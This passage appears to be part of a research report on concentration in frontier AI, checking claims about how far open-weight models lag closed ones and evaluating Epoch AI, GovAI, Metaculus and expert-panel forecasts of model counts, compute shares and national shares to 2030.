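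On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model "within 93 days". By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro launched 52 days after the release of that model, Claude Fable 5.1, and Kimi's parameters were released 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. The 93 days is how old Fable 5.1's score was on 3 December. A few checks would catch this error and most others in lag claims.

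1. Find the two models and the two dates, and redo the subtraction. If a claim names no earlier model that the follower has matched, it isn't a claim about lag.
2. Find out who chose the tests, and whether they chose them before seeing the scores. Treat a lag based on the follower's own selection as a minimum.
3. Look at how an older or smaller model scored on the same tests. If it is close to the leader, the tests are too easy to show a lag.
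4. Reject percentages of a leaderboard score, and don't convert points on one index into points on another.
5. Use a lag only for the domain it came from. For a question about cyberattacks, a result from simulated networks is more relevant than an index of office work, even if it comes from fewer tests.
6. Before calling a shorter lag a trend, check that the tests, the rule for ties and the follower's starting date are the same as in the earlier estimate.
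7. For a claim made in the week of a release, wait for results from testers who don't sell the model, and for the leaders' next release.
8. Decide whether the question concerns products or developers. If it concerns developers, widen the range by at least a month or two in the leaders' favor, and by less in the followers'.

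## Projecting the measures to 2030

Forecasters make projections for 2030 by extending a quantity that has changed steadily and working out what it implies for the number of models, a developer's share of compute or a follower's lag. Two teams using the same database have reached conclusions that sound opposite. Several projections are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Epoch AI's forecast of model counts

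Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above compute thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP. A notable model is one that set a benchmark record, drew many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or is historically important. Later versions built on the same training run don't count separately.

The forecast has six inputs. Multiplying three of them gives the largest training run in a future year:

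Largest run = cost of the chip cluster × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

For example, the cluster that trained Grok-3 cost an estimated $4 billion. At about $36,000 for each H100 with its share of the servers and networking, that buys 111,000 chips. If each chip averages half its rated 16-bit speed for 100 days, the run uses 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26. Each year in the median forecast, spending on the largest cluster roughly triples, speed per dollar grows by 30% and the run gets 13% longer.

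The other three inputs are the number of notable models per year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of model sizes below the largest. Epoch AI adjusts the spread until the right number of models exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute, then randomly draws a year's worth of models from it and counts those above the threshold. Suppose the largest run takes 10^28 FLOP and developers publish 100 notable models that year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 1% of the largest run. If 40% of models have historically exceeded that fraction, the forecast adds about 40 models.

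Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to make three scenarios.

| In 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All notable models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

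The median scenario extends trends that go back to 2010. In the conservative one, AI progress disappoints, and spending levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. Epoch AI initially assumed higher spending in the median and aggressive scenarios, but cut it after adding up the electricity that all the projected models would need. Even after that cut, training in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, but Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centers to have around 100 that year.

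The range from 61 to 528 gives very little information about concentration. With the median inputs, the largest run of 2030 takes roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so a developer could train models a thousand times smaller than the leader's and still add to the count of models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's sensitivity test supports this, since changing the number of models near the largest run has a large effect on the count in the first years but little effect by 2030.

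The number of runs near the largest one (3, 11 or 56) is the part that bears on concentration, and Epoch AI assumed it as an input. The median of 11 extends growth of 11% a year, and the conservative 3 is the median of past years. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak.

These are also counts of models, and Epoch AI left the number of developers for future work. In the conservative scenario, it assumes that only one or two developers can sustain the spending. For the other scenarios, its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives a crude ratio of 2.75 models per developer (33 models from 12 developers). At that ratio, 11 models would come from four developers and 56 from about twenty. Both developer counts are probably too low, because the list covers more than two years of releases and each developer releases fewer models in a single year.

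### The GovAI forecast to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts with the world's total computing power and works down to individual models. It assumes computing power used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, with 40% of it going to training released models through 2026 and 30% afterwards. Models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute get about 90% of that training compute, the next tenfold band gets about 9%, and so on. The program then draws models at random in each band until they have used up the band's compute.

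The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first row supports a headline that frontier AI is spreading fast, since its count rises almost twelvefold in three years, while the second row's count stays flat. Most of the contrast arises because the first row uses an absolute threshold and the second a relative one. The rest arises because the first row is a running total, which would rise even if developers published the same number of large models every year. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives about 7, 17, 23 and 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP, a fivefold rise.

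The flat second row follows from the assumptions. A rough version of the calculation is

Models near the largest run = 0.9 / (largest run's share of training compute × average size of these models, as a fraction of the largest)

GovAI assumes the largest training run uses between 5% and 50% of all training compute, with a middle value of 16%. If the models near it average 40% of its size, the formula gives 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4), or 14 models. A share of 5% gives 45 models, and a share of 50% gives between four and five. The formula does not include the world's total compute, so the count stays level however fast compute grows. GovAI forecasts no change in the count from 2025 to 2028 largely because it assumes the same range of shares for each of those years.

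The assumption is defensible. By GovAI's count, developers released 7, 19, 16 and 11 such models in the years 2020 to 2023, which shows little trend. But Epoch AI's median of 11 in 2030, projected back at 11% a year, implies only about 9 in 2028, while GovAI forecasts 15, even though both forecasts start from Epoch AI's database of notable models. That gap of about 6 models is a reasonable minimum for the error in either figure.

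GovAI tested its method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because GovAI had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the test years, and the intervals are wide (5 to 34 for 2021, for example). Epoch AI tested its extrapolations on held-out data, and they were off by an average of 5 models two years ahead and 8.5 models five years ahead.

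### What has happened since

Both forecasts date from spring 2025, and the first evidence was consistent with them. Epoch AI soon listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, already within GovAI's interval of 32 to 64 for the end of that year.

The forecasts look worse above 10^26 FLOP. GovAI's median for the end of 2026 is 24 models, and Epoch AI's for the start of 2027 is about 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Nobody outside the companies can count the real number, but Anthropic, which has been one of the two strongest developers, used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so both medians are probably too high. The low ends, 10 and 12, are still believable. GovAI also expected about two models above 10^27 FLOP by now, but the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September was still Grok 4, at half that level.

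Spending, though, is roughly on Epoch AI's median path, in which the largest cluster costs $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and the cost triples every year, reaching about $27 billion at the start of 2027. The Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in Indiana cost about $35 billion, including buildings, which is already close to the $30 billion at which the conservative scenario stops growing.

As far as anyone can tell, the expected spending did not lead to giant training runs. Developers seem to have used the new chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead. GovAI's method cannot account for a sharp shift of this kind before 2027, because it holds the share of compute used to train released models at 40% until then. Epoch AI's method has a similar weakness, because it calculates the size of the largest run directly from the cost of the largest cluster.

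If the frontier stalls and the largest run stays near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-tenth threshold for the relative count stays at 5 × 10^25, and more developers can afford to cross it each year. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run would then rise above GovAI's projected 14 to 16, while the number above 10^26 FLOP would fall short of its projection.

### Two developers' share of the world's compute

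Compute shares are easier to project because the arithmetic needs only two growth rates:

Share after t years = share now × (developers' yearly growth / world's yearly growth)^t

In May 2026, Epoch AI used this to show how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the world's AI computing power. If the two start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. The table shows this case with a starting world total of 100.

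| Year | World | The two developers | Everyone else | Share of the two | Everyone else's growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

In year six the two developers would need 81,920 units, more than the world's total of 72,900, so the trend can't continue that long. As the last column shows, Google's cloud customers, Meta's recommendation systems, the Chinese developers and everyone else would have to go from almost tripling their computing power each year to adding little.

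The alternative is for the world to build chips faster, but the money available limits this. Epoch AI put spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the two developers' growth depends on total production, quadrupling every year would require that spending to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically. It expects the leading developers to slow down, dominate the industry, or both within a few years.

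Newer data suggest a slower rise than in the illustration. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, so their combined spending is growing about 3.3-fold a year. World growth has slowed too. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

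If spending is a fair guide to computing power, the two developers' share grows by a factor of 3.3 / 2.6 a year, or about 27%. It would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 60% at the end of 2030. With the illustration's original ratio, an advantage of about 33% a year, it would reach 77%, and with an advantage of only 10% a year, about 30%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much faster the two developers grow than the world.

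The effect on concentration would be large at the upper end. Two developers with 40% of AI compute each would alone contribute 0.32 to the world HHI, so the effective number of users could be at most 3.1.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the change sooner. Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a short item on a Chinese financial news site, reports his forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. He expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. Newer chips do three to five times as much work per watt, so recent additions outweigh all older capacity. If the two companies start with 18% of the total and take half of each addition, their share approaches half but never passes it. To control most of the compute by 2028,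 they would have to take well over half of what the industry adds that year.

### Huawei's output and the regional shares

National projections depend heavily on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips (880,000 H100e), just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e. The projected ratio for 2028 is about 1%, with Huawei producing just under 1 million H100e and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

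These two percentages cover different sets of chips, so the drop between them does not by itself show a collapse. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor, and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to make it. The 2026 figure includes chips with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 chips that use a slower kind of memory. The 2028 figure includes only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which make up about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in the 2026 figure.

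On the 2028 basis, Huawei's output rises from about 1/200 of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1/100 in 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into usable memory and computing power per gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a combined gap of almost 200-fold. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold as Chinese factories expand, but the gap per gigabyte widens to ninefold, for a combined gap of about 100-fold.

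Huawei would still produce less than Nvidia under assumptions that raise its output. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e, less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

Huawei's chips supply only part of China's computing power, and imports can change faster than domestic production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the Trump administration's December 2025 announcement that it planned to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 equal about two thirds of what Huawei will make this year. A projection of China's share therefore depends mostly on American export policy and how well it works.

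Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects each region's share of the world's AI data-center capacity in 2031. It puts China at about 15%, Europe at slightly above 5% and all other countries outside the US at about 11%, which leaves a little under 70% for the US. The European figure is based on a list of known and announced projects, whose total capacity grows from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 in 2031, and assumes that companies build most of them. The Chinese figure follows forthcoming work by another forecasting group. The US share is the remainder, so any error in the other three changes it.

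Those shares would make the effective number of countries about 2.0, close to the 1.8 to 1.9 that customs records imply today. In an alternative scenario, Europe aims for a 15% share, taken mostly from America's, and the effective number rises to about 2.5.

The forecast is in gigawatts, which overstates China's share of computing power. Europe 2031 gives China's current share as 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. If that ratio stays the same, 15% of the gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7% of the computing power. The share of computing power could well be lower, since the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is widening.

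Europe 2031 projects a world total of about 370 gigawatts in 2031, several times the 100 that Epoch AI expected for 2030 when it judged its aggressive scenario unlikely. That makes it easier to imagine enough electricity for 56 models near the frontier, but it doesn't show that developers would have the money or the need for that many training runs.

### Extrapolating the lag

In June 2026, Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how far open-weight models lagged closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index over time and drew a line of best fit. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026 (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*).

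Open-weight models had not caught up by that date. On 3 December itself, Raschka measured the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as 93 days behind on the related Progress Index.

Dborin did not believe the line either, because when he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks and averaged the lags, the trend was almost flat, at just under five months. Coding accounted for much of the improvement, with a lag that fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests the lag grew moderately. For 3 December, a forecast of no change from that average would have been off by nearly two months, and the line to zero was off by three. One date on a slightly different index is not enough to show which method is better. However, extending the straight line past zero would also put open-weight models several months ahead in 2027, which nothing in the data supports.

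SemiAnalysis proposed a different trend in August. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match each era's first leading closed model. They took nearly 17 months in the first era (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 405B), 8.5 in the second, and 4.8 or 6 in the third, depending on whether the era starts with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with each era. Another halving would shorten it to two or three months.

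Three points chosen after the fact are weak evidence of a trend, and with the six-month figure the last step isn't a halving. The larger problem is that leaders keep releasing models while followers catch up. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading companies released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third, or 3.6 with the six-month figure. Followers now reach an old target in fewer months, but by then the leaders are at least as many releases past it as before.

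Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) imply another date for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones, around August 2027 if current trends hold. The figures use data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. Closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do, which amounts to a lag of 4.4 months. But task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so at those rates the gap would close in about 11 months. Mozilla does not make this forecast, and it notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. There is little reason to trust this extrapolation more than Dborin's.

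Estimates that assume no trend have done rather better. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Against this, it cites Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, but his estimate held up. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills. The recent average of a measured lag is a better forecast for next year than any trend line fitted to it, until the lag moves clearly outside its range of recent years.

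### What could break the trends

Training cost could raise or lower the number of frontier developers. The $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 equals a fifth of the whole industry's annual spending in 2026, and few companies could pay for one. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year according to published estimates that Epoch AI cites. Over four years, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to about 10^25 at the slow rate and about 10^23 at the fast one. More developers could then reach today's level, though not necessarily the level of 2030, since the leaders benefit from the same algorithms.

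Distillation matters because followers have so much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold shortfall should put a follower about 17 months behind. If better algorithms also triple what every developer gets from its compute each year, the expected lag is about 10 months. The measured lag of Chinese models in 2026 is closer to six months. If followers really have a tenth of the leaders' compute, they must be getting roughly two and a half to four and a half times as much from each unit of it.

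Epoch AI's review suggests that distillation could supply most of that. It tentatively concludes, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut compute several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation also needs little data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distillation has limits, especially for small models. On a hard mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, while the models distilled from it scored 73% with 32 billion parameters, 56% with 7 billion and 29% with 1.5 billion.

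If leaders keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, followers can no longer train on those models' outputs, and the lag could lengthen toward the 10 to 17 months that compute alone would predict. Copying published ideas is a weaker substitute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months. Even a follower that learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months for a training run, so a developer that only copies would lag by at least about that long.

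Epoch AI expected in April that export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China would keep the compute gap between American and Chinese developers from narrowing much in the next two to three years. It was much less sure about the years after that. Looser controls, more smuggling or more renting of compute abroad would each help Chinese developers, and stricter enforcement would hurt them. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

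The open-weight lag could also jump for reasons unrelated to ability. Meta and Alibaba have both moved toward closed releases at times, and if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' weights, open-weight models would fall behind while Chinese models did not. Forecasts for 2030 should therefore specify whether they are about open-weight models or Chinese models.

The hardest trend break to foresee is AI speeding up AI research. The leaders have the best models and the most chips, so they could gain more than their rivals. In April, Epoch AI judged these gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Suppose a follower is 5 points behind on the ECI and both sides gain 14 points a year, which makes the lag about four months. If AI tools raise the leader's pace to 21 points a year and the follower stays at 14, the gap after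 one year is 12 points and the lag is about seven months. After two years, the gap is 19 points and the lag is about eleven months. This can happen without any difference in compute, and it would not show up in either of the model-count forecasts.

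## What forecasters and experts have predicted

Another way to get a number for 2030 is to ask people who follow AI what they expect. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probabilities into a community forecast, has collected answers about frontier developers since 2023. In November 2025, its users expected there to be six "frontier AI labs" at the end of that year. Whether that was a good forecast depends mostly on what counts as a frontier lab.

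### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus users opened three questions about frontier AI labs in May 2023. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) opened on 2 May, seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) followed on 17 May, and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) on 30 May. Two more questions run until 2030.

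| Question | Forecasters | Latest forecast | Outcome or closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a non-democracy have a frontier lab before 2026? | 43 | 85% | Yes, 6 September 2023 |
| Will China have a frontier lab before 2026? | 136 | 83% | Yes, 28 May 2024 |
| How many frontier labs will there be on 31 December 2025? | 67 | 6 (November 2025) | Closed 31 December 2025 |
| How many new labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding, before 2030? | 41 | None or one 50%, two or three 33% (June 2026) | 1 January 2030 |
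| How much larger will the largest model from a non-authoritarian country be than the largest from an authoritarian one? | 24 | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP (September 2025) | 1 January 2030 |

### A definition based on training compute

The 2023 questions defined a frontier lab by training compute. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, copied a companion question about safety statements, along with its list of qualifying labs. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* listed four qualifying labs on 28 April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified with about ten times more training compute.

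This did not take test scores or customers into account, and the membership did not last. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP includes only four of those eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta). The list's other eight developers were in neither 2023 group. One of them, xAI, had the largest training run of all, and Elon Musk did not announce the company until July 2023.

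The non-democracy question, the first to resolve, set a low bar. It resolved Yes on 6 September 2023, the day the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which is probably the model that led to that resolution. Hardly anyone would now call the institute a leader in AI. It trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers gives an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, less than half of what a model needed to get onto Epoch AI's list two years later.

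The China question resolved almost nine months after that, in May 2024. A Chinese model first matched GPT-4 that same month, 14 months after GPT-4's release. A Chinese lab could therefore count as a frontier lab by compute while the best Chinese model was more than a year behind, so the 83% was not a forecast that China would catch up.

### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is a common way to grade a yes-or-no forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The 85% forecast scores 0.15², or about 0.023, and the 83% forecast scores 0.17², or about 0.029.

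Those good scores are weak evidence of skill. If both probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, both events would happen 71% of the time. The events were not independent, since a Chinese frontier lab would have settled both questions. The percentages are also the last ones before each question resolved, so they may partly reflect news that arrived after it opened. The clearest sign of foresight is that the crowd favored the correct outcomes on questions that then resolved 28 and 19 months before the deadline.

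The lab count is harder to score. Epoch AI's compute estimates for mid-2025 produce quite different counts depending on the rule used. Metaculus' median forecast rose from 5.2 labs in February 2025 (27 forecasters) to 5.6 in September (52) and 6.0 in November (67). In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), the middle half of the November forecast runs from 4.6 to 8.1 labs.

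| Rule for a frontier lab | Bar in mid-2025 | Developers above it | Position in the November forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 | Inside the middle half |
| Fixed bar of 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 12 | Above it |
| Fixed bar at the level of Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | At least 13 | Above it |

The crowd's forecast did well under the moving bar, but under either fixed bar the number of labs was at least twice the crowd's median. Forecasters seem to have had a moving bar in mind. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a lab that kept pace would increase its training compute tenfold in only 17 months. Under a fixed bar, all four of the labs next in line in April 2023 could therefore have qualified by about October 2024, bringing the total to eight before counting newcomers. A forecast of six labs at the end of 2025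 makes sense only if the bar rose or several labs gave up.

The middle half of the November forecast ran from fewer than five labs to more than eight, even though the deadline was less than two months away and no developer could plan and finish an unexpected giant training run in that time. On Manifold, the estimate for the same date rose from 5.3 in October to 6.5 by mid-December. The forecasters were mostly unsure how much compute each company had already used and how the question would treat it. For a 2030 question, this uncertainty will be worse because developers now disclose less, and it adds to the uncertainty about the future.

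### New labs among the leaders

Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) covers only entry, while a count of leading labs in 2030 also depends on how many current leaders fall behind. The first 14 forecasters gave 44% to none or one, 38% to two or three, and 18% to four or more. In November 2025, 33 forecasters thought two or three slightly more likely than none or one (45% against 41%). By June 2026, the forecast was 50% for none or one and 33% for two or three. The June forecast averages about two new labs if each band is counted at its midpoint.

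That average implies roughly six or seven labs in 2030, if two entrants join the six labs expected at the end of 2025 and one or two fall behind, as Microsoft did after 2023. The count could be one lower, because xAI may be included in both the six labs and the two entrants. xAI trained Grok-3, then the largest known model, within 19 months of the company's public launch, so it seems to fit the question's description. If it counts, forecasters who answer "none or one" expect no other newcomer to do the same this decade.

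The question also excludes slower entrants. Moonshot, founded in 2023, took about three years to come close to the leaders, so it would not qualify as a new leading lab based on its 2026 models. A lab that qualifies in 2027 might also fall behind again by 2030.

Limited funding is a good reason to expect few newcomers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert expects private investment in AI to reach $260 billion in 2030, twice the 2024 figure. The data series behind this forecast mostly tracks funding for startups. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training cluster of 2030 costs $200 billion, so a startup that wanted one a tenth of that size would need about 8% of that year's private investment. A few startups could raise that much, but twenty could not, because together they would need more than the entire $260 billion.

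Mergers can also reduce the number of leaders. In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 47% chance that two top AI labs would merge by the end of 2027. That looks high, since antitrust agencies would presume a merger between two of the top three developers to be illegal. Forecasts of the number of leaders in 2030 should still account for mergers.

### The compute gap between authoritarian and other countries

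The median forecast for the 2030 compute gap, 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was out of date when it appeared on Metaculus in September 2025. The largest known run was then Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest estimate for a Chinese developer on Epoch AI's list was 3.6 × 10^25, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. The gap was about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 17 times the median forecast and above the forecast's 75th percentile (3.4 × 10^26).

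For the median forecast to come true, authoritarian countries would have to almost catch up. If the largest American run in 2030 used 10^27 FLOP, the largest Chinese one would have to use at least 9.7 × 10^26. Some of the 24 forecasters may expect that, but it is more likely that many of them answered when training runs were much smaller and never updated their forecasts. The median is even smaller than the gap in late 2023 between Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10^25 FLOP) and Falcon 180B.

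The difference between the two sides' largest training runs was a poor measure. If both runs grow fivefold, the difference does too, although neither side has gained on the other. The ratio, about 14 to 1 in September 2025, would stay the same. The question also depends on where a model is "from", which would be hard to decide if an American company trained one at the planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

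### What the expert panel was asked

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts more carefully than a public website does. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations for the panel and has surveyed them every month since June 2025. The median participant spends 44 minutes on a survey. The third survey included a question directly relevant to concentration, about the scores the best open-weight and best closed models would have at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030.

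Murphy and colleagues gave the panelists these starting values, from September 2025.

| Benchmark | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 (hard mathematics) | 2.1% (Kimi K2) | 24.8% (GPT-5) | 22.7 |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 0.0% (Kimi K2) | 8.3% (GPT-5) | 8.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 65.4% (Kimi K2) | 70.8% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 5.4 |
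| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 1.3% (DeepSeek-R1) | 16% (Grok 4) | 14.7 |
| Mean | 17.2% | 30.0% | 12.8 |

Every open-weight model in the table is Chinese and every closed one is American, so until that changes, a forecast of the gap between open and closed models is nearly a forecast of the gap between the two countries. It doesn't measure how concentrated capability is among the companies making closed models. The "best closed model" is a composite of products from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the gap would be the same if one company had made all of them.

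The means also depend on whether the two FrontierMath rows count as one benchmark or two. The description of the method refers to three benchmarks, but the starting values average four rows, which gives FrontierMath half the weight. If its two rows counted as one, the starting gap would be 11.9 points instead of 12.8. The difference is small now but could grow if open-weight models catch up in software but not in mathematics.

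The larger difficulty is that a gap in percentage points rises and then falls as a benchmark gets easier for everyone, even if the followers never gain ground. For example, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early 2026 was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the follower stayed exactly 8 points behind on the index, the gap in percentage points would still rise and then fall on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1.

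| Leader's capability | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| 164 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 200 | 98% | 96% | 2 |

An expert who expects this lag to stay constant should therefore forecast a wide score gap for some years and a narrow one later. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, the leader would move from the second row to the third in about two and a half years. An expert may forecast a narrow gap for 2030 only because they expect the benchmarks to be nearly solved by then. To read the panel's answers as forecasts of concentration, an analyst would have to convert them into lags, which requires each panelist's forecast of how fast the leaders will improve.

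Fast progress could let a leader pull away if AI does much of the research, so the panel's views on the speed of progress also matter here. The panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Murphy and colleagues write that the average expert sees a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI can outperform the best human workers. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal criticizes reading the answers as probabilities. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while believing that the chance of rapid progress is close to zero. The 23% is an expected share of votes and shouldn't be used as a probability in a forecast.

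### Who will be in first place

Two published predictions concern who leads, not how many labs share the lead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard such as Arena's or the Artificial Analysis index. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* counts only a lead in broad capability that survives routine leaderboard updates.

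That rule excludes the two closest calls of 2026, Kimi K3's first place on Arena for web pages and Kimi K3.1 Pro's brief second place on the Artificial Analysis index. The State of AI Report argued that margins had become so thin that an overtake was "a matter of release timing". This is right about single benchmarks, where DeepSeek-R1 narrowly beat OpenAI's o1 in early 2025. A broad index is harder to win by good timing, because the American developers release models so often.

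*Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells automated forecasts, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will hold first place on a major index for at least 91 days in total during 2027, with ties counting half. It puts the chance that an open-weight model reaches first place at all at 35 to 45%. Dividing 13% by that range implies that a model that gets there has roughly a one in three chance of holding first place for 91 days.

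The second step looks generous, because the median lead lasts only about seven weeks, so an open-weight model would need the equivalent of two typical leads in one year. The first step is harder to judge because the forecast dates from mid-2026, before both Kimi releases, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 9 points behind. Even so, a brief Chinese lead in 2027 is probably much more likely than a lasting one, and only a lasting one would change how many countries an analyst should count at the frontier.

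### One or two leaders, a handful, or many

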